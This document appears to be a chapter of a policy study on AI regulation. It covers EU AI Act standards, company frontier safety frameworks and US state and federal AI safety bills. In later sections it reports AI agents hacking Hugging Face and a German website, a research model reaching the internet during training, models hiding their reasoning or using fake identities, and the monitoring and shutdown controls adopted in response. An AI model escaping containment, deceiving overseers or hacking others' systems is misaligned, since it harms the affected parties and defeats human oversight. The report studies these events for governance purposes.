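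The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and concludes that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much.

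Each month of postponement also lets more high-risk systems qualify for an exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. (The original Act gave systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.) French academicians objected to a similar exemption for Pauwels's gasometer. The European exemption may be less generous than it looks, since providers often update AI systems.

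### Which standards existed by late 2026

The table shows the state of the ten subjects. It draws mainly on a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and on project records from DIN, the German standards body, including *AI trustworthiness framework*.

| Subject | Document | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, with legal effect from October |
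| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft dated September |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft dated January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development in July |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July |
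| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | New project in August |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | New project in August |

A published standard gains legal effect only after the European Commission checks it against the Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the listing date for the quality management standard.

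The finished standard concerns how a company organises itself. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. A quality management system should make mistakes less likely, but it does not limit how many an AI system may make. Work on accuracy and robustness, the two subjects closest to that question, was furthest behind. Those projects began on 4 August 2026, two days after the requirements were originally due to apply.

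The work is older than that start date suggests, because DIN has a record of an earlier project on both accuracy and robustness that began in May 2025. The committee seems to have reassigned that project's number, because a later DIN record under the old title describes a draft about transparency. Despite the earlier start, the committee had still not produced a draft on accuracy or robustness for public comment.

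### Why the standards were late

The committee received the request more than a year before the law's text was final, so it had to start while legislators were still negotiating the duties the standards were meant to explain. The work also depends on agreement among many experts, most of whom have other jobs.

By July 2026 the international committee on AI had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. European standards writers could borrow from these, but many define terms or help an organisation manage its own affairs. The European standards have to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside the organisation, such as a job applicant whom the software rejects.

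Accuracy and robustness probably came last mainly because their requirements were harder to write. Companies have had quality management systems for decades, and the committee could adapt that experience to AI. For performance, it had to find requirements that would suit both an exam-marking program and a medical scanner. StandICT.eu's call for volunteers, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, shows that the committee was seeking experts to supply this content.

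Critics also object to how the committee works. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, concerned the transparency of the standards bodies and the range of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make sure the process became more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the delay came from technical difficulty or from members with an interest in weak standards.

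### What a testable accuracy requirement would contain

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to flag chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung, and 200 in every 10,000 do. A system that never flags anything is right 98 per cent of the time but is useless. A system that finds 190 of the 200 cases and raises 980 false alarms is right only 90.1 per cent of the time, but it could save lives. A standard that set a minimum for overall accuracy would therefore favour the useless system.

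The committee would have to choose better measures, such as *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that the system finds, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients that it correctly identifies as healthy. It would also have to define a real case. If one radiologist's opinion decides what counts as a real case, the test measures only agreement with that radiologist, so the standard might require two readers or a more precise scan.

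Next comes the number of cases. Suppose the standard requires a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, a test without any misses must have n real cases, where

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 59

Good systems would often fail this test. A system with a true sensitivity of 99 per cent would miss at least one of the 59 cases, and so fail, about 45 per cent of the time. A test with 153 cases that allows up to three misses protects equally well against bad systems, and the system with 99 per cent sensitivity would pass it about 93 per cent of the time.

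If the system must also work for both sexes and in three age groups, the test needs 153 X-rays that show the condition from each of the six groups, or 918 in all. If 2 per cent of X-rays show the condition, the hospital must collect about 45,900, and more if some groups are rare. None may come from the training data. The standard would also need to specify when a software update requires a new test.

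Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change. A standard could require the same sensitivity on images that are slightly rotated or noisy, or that come from another brand of scanner. Engineers can sometimes prove robustness mathematically, and Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes a formal proof method for neural networks. Engineers might prove, for example, that the system gives the same answer whenever each pixel in an image changes by less than a set amount. The proof covers only changes of that kind, and a new scanner may alter images in other ways.

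Engineers know how to do most of this. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises a draft on computer vision that covers how to choose, apply and interpret such measurements. Choosing the 95 per cent figure is harder. The right figure depends on what happens to the patients the system misses and on how well doctors do without it, so a single number can't suit every use. A general standard may have to let each provider choose and justify a figure. The Act already requires providers to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. An inspector could then check whether a system achieves its stated accuracy, but would have less basis for deciding whether that accuracy was good enough.

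### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can perform many tasks. Legislators added these rules while negotiating over the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had not included them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

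As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and it published in July 2025. By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

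The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, and must always consider four of them: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's control.

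The code also requires a company to decide who is responsible for what. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, distinguishes overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and giving independent assurance. Other dangerous industries also separate these roles. This part of the code still needed the report's interpretation fifteen months after the code was published, so even the code's organisational duties were not fully specified at the start.

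The code leaves the main decision about the level of danger to the companies. Each defines its own risk levels and criteria for what is acceptable, and must justify them. This is closer to a safety case than to the French boiler formula, and as with a safety case, a regulator has difficulty judging whether a company's conclusion is strict enough.

The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a binding act, on the ground that they have "limited legal effect". A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

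The duties on these models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

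The Commission has used the mildest of these powers. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to a news report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaigners and some members of the European Parliament urged it to go further, if necessary to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked that the EU be able to verify figures such as test results. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, but the criticism is sound, because a regulator that depends on a company's own evaluations can find gaps in the company's argument more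 easily than it can detect false results.

Still, the existing powers were of some use after the incidents of 2026. When an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems that July, the rules for serious incidents had existed for a year, so the Commission could ask questions under a law already in force.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the amendment was adopted.

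This requirement came after harm had occurred. The EU justified it by citing the "widespread use" of such systems since the original Act, and described the images as sexual violence, in particular against women. But an app called DeepNude had already drawn international attention in 2019 for undressing women in photographs. The EU adopted the original Act five years later without banning such apps, so the harm helps to explain the ban but not its delay.

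The core of the ban could apply without a committee first writing a standard, because people can recognise the forbidden result. The ban covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. It does not cover cartoons, or changes that make an existing image no more explicit. An app sold for undressing people in photographs without their consent is clearly illegal, even if its provider has good quality management.

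General image generators are a harder case. A provider breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. The amendment gives examples of these measures, including training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output, but sets no maximum failure rate. This leaves much the same gap as in the accuracy requirement, except that an inspector can test a generator by trying to produce the images.

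### Was the Act premature?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. Their complaint about the high-risk duties was reasonable, because the technical standards for those duties existed only as drafts. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including start-ups, about the draft standards. A large company can pay lawyers to guess what "appropriate" will mean, but a small one may spend its money on measures that the final standard makes useless.

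Others see the postponement as a victory for industry lobbying. Machines with AI no longer fall under the Act's main high-risk rules. The official reason was to avoid overlapping rules, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a weak source, attributes the change to pressure from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, so the protection should continue under that regulation.

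The dates suggest that both sides are partly right. The standards bodies reported delays in April 2025, before the companies' letter and seven months before the Commission proposed the amendment, so lobbying is not needed to explain why the standards were missing. Their absence helps explain why legislators had to respond, but legislators did not have to postpone the duties for everyone. The Act lets the Commission write its own *common specifications* when the standards bodies fail to deliver, and it had not done so. Perhaps its officials had no better idea than the committee what to write, or perhaps postponement was easier because industry wanted it.

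The standards also probably would not have come sooner if the EU had waited to legislate. The Commission's request gave the committee its subjects and a reason to hurry, and without the Act, a finished standard would not have helped anyone meet a legal duty. The French government also adopted its boiler ordinance before it could explain how to apply all of it, but engineers could already check some of the requirements, such as the pressure test. The AI Act's performance requirements included no similar minimum that could be enforced while the standards were unfinished.

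The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards on accuracy and robustness are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to write the details itself, enforce the Act's general wording or postpone the duties again.

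## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

Under the EU's code of practice, each AI company decides how much danger is acceptable. Some companies had been doing so for almost two years before the code appeared. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, according to OpenAI (2025). Each is a *frontier safety framework*, a company's published rules for how it will test its strongest models and what it will do if they reach set levels of danger.

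These frameworks are anticipatory requirements, because the companies wrote them before AI had caused any of the catastrophes they address. They are also unusual in that each company writes its own requirements, tests its own models and decides whether the results should delay its own products. A French boiler maker, by contrast, had to satisfy a state engineer, and a British mill owner who wanted insurance had to satisfy the insurer's inspector.

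### From a capability to a safeguard

A company first names an ability a model might have that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then sets a *capability threshold*, the point at which this ability becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It tests its models for signs that they have reached the threshold. If one has, the company must add the safeguards, and in the strictest frameworks it must stop development or release until they are in place.

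METR, a group that tests AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include conditions for halting development and a promise to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, because a test that underestimates a model could wrongly place it below the threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The framework requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches "High" before releasing it. For a model that reaches "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

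This method can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. For example, without anyone making a weapon, a tester can find out whether a model gives useful advice on how to make one.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. The fourth concerns models that can automate research, though for now Anthropic tests only whether they can automate AI research. Anthropic worries that such models could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers would develop very quickly.

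Anthropic considers this threshold met if either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times what those employees cost.

The other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, and it must be plausible that automated research is responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and also use it three times as efficiently, so that the effective amount grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

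9 × 9 = 81

The effective amount would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that progress has become harder, so that human researchers alone would manage only 3-fold growth a year, and that AI tools raise this to 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because they fit two years of 3-fold growth into one, but the threshold is not met because 9-fold growth is no faster than before. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, arguing that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway one. The argument is reasonable, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress without the threshold being met.

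If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the findings. It promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must then match their safeguards. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

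Words such as "dramatic", "plausible", "clear evidence" and "significant lead" leave room for judgement. The factor of five and the doubling reduce that room somewhat, but Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to turn into something measurable. Who exercises the judgement may matter more than the wording. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers would pose anyway, the board and a body of trustees must also approve. Anthropic guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a model past this threshold and omits so much that outsiders could not judge it, or when the trustees ask for one.

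### Nine versions in under three years

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

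Anthropic's own record of changes shows movement in both directions:

| Date | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Full tests at least every six months instead of three; ability to self-replicate leads only to more testing and preparation |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
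| May 2025 | None | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No unconditional promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Trustees can demand an outside review | None |
| July 2026 | Company must disclose when it removes material from public reports | Fewer staff see the full reports; steady progress does not meet the research threshold |

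Some of the looser rules may have improved safety. Anthropic found that requiring tests every three months pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Other loosened rules are harder to assess from outside. When Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard in 2025, it argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be correct, but the change also saved the company some work.

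Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. The company does not have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect, whereas a legislature usually debates an amendment in public before adopting it.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic made this decision before the model had caused any public harm, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Its main worry was hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

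This precaution came before any harm, but a threshold does not seem to have triggered it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. None of the four thresholds in the July version covers hacking, and the record of changes since April does not mention removing one that did. However, version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic might pause development or release in cases its formal commitments did not cover, and Mythos Preview soon became such a case. The judgement of the people in charge therefore explains the decision better than the framework does.

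Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, which would have helped advertise the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, separated the skill of finding a software flaw from that of *exploiting* one, which means working out how to use a known flaw in an attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

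The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million worth of use of its model, so they may have searched harder. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

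Britain's AI Security Institute, which had access to the model, also found a step up in capability (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). According to Epoch AI, it was the first model to complete the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Even the narrower finding supports restricting access, because Epoch AI expected that if access were wide, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

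The restriction ended on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic may have built better ones in the meantime, and defenders had gained some time. But no written threshold had led to the restriction, so outsiders had no written condition for checking whether it should end.

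### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

OpenAI changed its rules after its agent broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Many of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework applied at release, so they offered limited protection against an unreleased model.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework, which it admitted was out of date. Less than four weeks later, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI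 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), Astra was on the market and so popular that OpenAI was short of computing power. The safeguards may have been good enough, but under the framework OpenAI itself decided whether they had "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

In a near miss on 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training, despite OpenAI's attempts to prevent this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

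The company published its new rules on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages, and it must pass a safety review before it moves to the next:

- In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Frontier training takes place without an internet connection.
- When staff use the model for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI first tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor.
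- Before public release, OpenAI carries out more tests, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

One unusually precise new requirement is that a central system must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could check this with a stopwatch, which is not true of "sufficiently minimized". The limit would have made little difference in September, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Work now also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and this rule probably matters more.

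OpenAI also began to ask for safety cases, the structured arguments that nuclear and offshore operators must write. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so these documents would not yet have to meet the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

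OpenAI wrote the new rules in response to an intrusion and a near miss, but before any AI accident on the scale that recent American legislation addresses. Much of their content did not depend on these incidents. Engineers could have predicted that a model with a route to the internet might use it. OpenAI had recognised this hazard but not yet removed it, having announced tighter network controls a month before the September near miss.

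### What companies know, and what they have to lose

The best argument for letting companies write these requirements is that they know the most about their models. OpenAI had evidence of Astra's hacking ability before the public could use the model, and its engineers knew where in their systems they could cut off a model's output. Outsiders can learn some of this, as the British institute did with Mythos Preview, but usually later and only if the company cooperates.

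Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI published its stage-by-stage rules 59 days after the September near miss, while most of the European standards for AI are more than a year behind their original deadline. Company rules can also provide a basis for law. GovAI describes the AI frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, although voluntary boiler inspection in Britain probably delayed legislation. OpenAI now covers its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and keeps its older framework for practices that go beyond them.

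Competition is the main argument against having companies write their own safety frameworks. A company that stops alone loses ground to rivals and may not make the world safer, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, but agreement looked difficult. OpenAI's twelve-day halt later that month shows that a company will stop alone briefly, but it is weak evidence that one would stop for a year.

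People outside the companies also cannot enforce most of the promises. European officials can punish a company for breaching the AI Act, but not for withdrawing a promise that went beyond it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. A board committee oversees those leaders. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe. Brundage and colleagues compare this sort of arrangement to companies "checking their own homework". Developers who give outsiders access to confidential information usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

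*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because the models had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. The most advanced models had also sometimes hidden or misrepresented their reasoning, which undermines the tests that every capability threshold depends on.

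The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. But these sources know more about the unreleased models than any outside critic. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Both replies are consistent with what the companies did in 2026, but neither gives outsiders the power to make them do it again.

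Anthropic also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July intrusion supports this, and it counts against keeping the strongest models for internal use only, an option both companies are discussing. A threshold that applied only at release would never take effect for those models, however dangerous they became. The newer frameworks partly address this. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, and OpenAI reviews a model before its staff can use it for everyday work.

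Both companies now ask for outside rules. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to impose safety and security requirements on developers. A company may easily support rules modelled on its own framework, so these statements do not prove that either company would accept strict ones. But if Anthropic is right that it cannot promise to stop unless its rivals stop too, a stronger commitment would require a rule that binds them all.

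## AI safety law in the United States since 2024

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI. California and New York had both passed one before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into another company's systems. Most of the stricter federal proposals came later, and their sponsors cite that break-in and others like it. Much of what is in the new bills is older than the incidents, even though the timing suggests that the incidents led to the stricter rules.

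### California's first attempt, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Outside estimates at the time put every released model below 10²⁶ operations, so the bill probably covered no model already in use.

SB 1047 addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone to make. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Nothing of this kind had happened anywhere, so the case for the bill rested on experts' warnings and on what smaller models could already do.

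Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. It could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, have a yearly outside audit. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, a limit of at least $10 million for any model the bill covered. For later violations the limit was 30 per cent.

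An inspector could test the shutdown requirement. "Unreasonable risk" was much less precise, and there was no agreed way to measure it. The word "appropriate" in the EU's AI Act has the same problem.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a rule based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

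A size threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, because the largest models are the ones whose abilities nobody has seen before. The objection about size still has some force. If developers used computing power three times as efficiently each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, after two years they could match a model of 10²⁶ operations with a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is well below the threshold. Regulating by use instead would work for a medical scanner but do little about a general chatbot that can help someone make a weapon.

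### Disclosure instead of prohibition

After the veto, legislators in several states asked less of developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, found that state bills had shifted towards transparency and away from liability. It named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Michigan as the most significant. All three would require large developers to publish their policies for assessing and limiting risks and for keeping models secure.

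Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law drew on a report by experts Newsom had asked for advice. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would still have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

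| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
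| Highest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

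The companies still decide what goes into their frameworks, but the state can now punish a company for breaking its published promises. This power is limited because a company can change its promises without the state's approval, though it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

The fines are also small for these companies. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.02 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU's limit of 3 per cent would allow a fine of $150 million against the same company. A state fine could still hurt a company's reputation, and a company that breaks several promises can face several fines.

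*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. One reason may be that this requirement adds little work for the large developers, since several had been publishing frameworks since 2023. California and New York passed disclosure laws before there were any serious incidents to cite, but each dropped a proposed outright ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the sponsors of a federal bill listed alongside the California and New York laws in July 2026.

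It is too early to say how well SB 53 works. Companies report incidents to California's emergency services office, which does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. The public learned of this on 4 September from a Reuters report, which said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists this together with the intrusion OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also lists a British government report of an Anthropic model that took on several fake identities, and OpenAI's release of a model that was harder to monitor than earlier ones.

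The two break-ins did some harm to the owners of the systems, although nobody is known to have died or been injured. The harder-to-monitor model was a new hazard because it made future accidents more likely to go unnoticed. The harm from these events was far below the state laws' thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Under those laws, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-ins. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by a group that studies technology law, explains that the state definitions of a safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, bodily injury or loss of property, unless a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks a company without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer could therefore fall outside the definition. Legislators had written the reporting rule with catastrophes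 in mind, and it was least reliable for near misses, which regulators could learn from before a catastrophe happens.

### Bills that were older than the break-ins

The change in Washington began before the July disclosure. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates it to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. Until then, the Trump administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had mostly tried to override state AI safety laws. The announcement gave evidence of what a model could do before any accident had happened.

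In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report before each release, tell the government about accidents and undergo audits. FPF notes that an incident did not have to cause actual harm to count, which went further than the state laws.

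On 23 July, the same week as OpenAI's disclosure, the sponsors introduced the part on the most capable models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says it came seven weeks after the draft, which it calls fast for Congress. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin called the break-out "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

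Houchin's remark is a good argument for the bill but cannot explain where the bill came from, since its core already existed in June. Congress had likewise begun work on its first steamboat law before the Moselle exploded in 1838. Between June and July, one clause changed to also count a model's deception of its developer as an incident. The break-out may have prompted this change, but the sponsors could as easily have copied it from the state laws.

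The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill introduced that day, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier, although the new bill looks at first like a direct response to an escaped agent.

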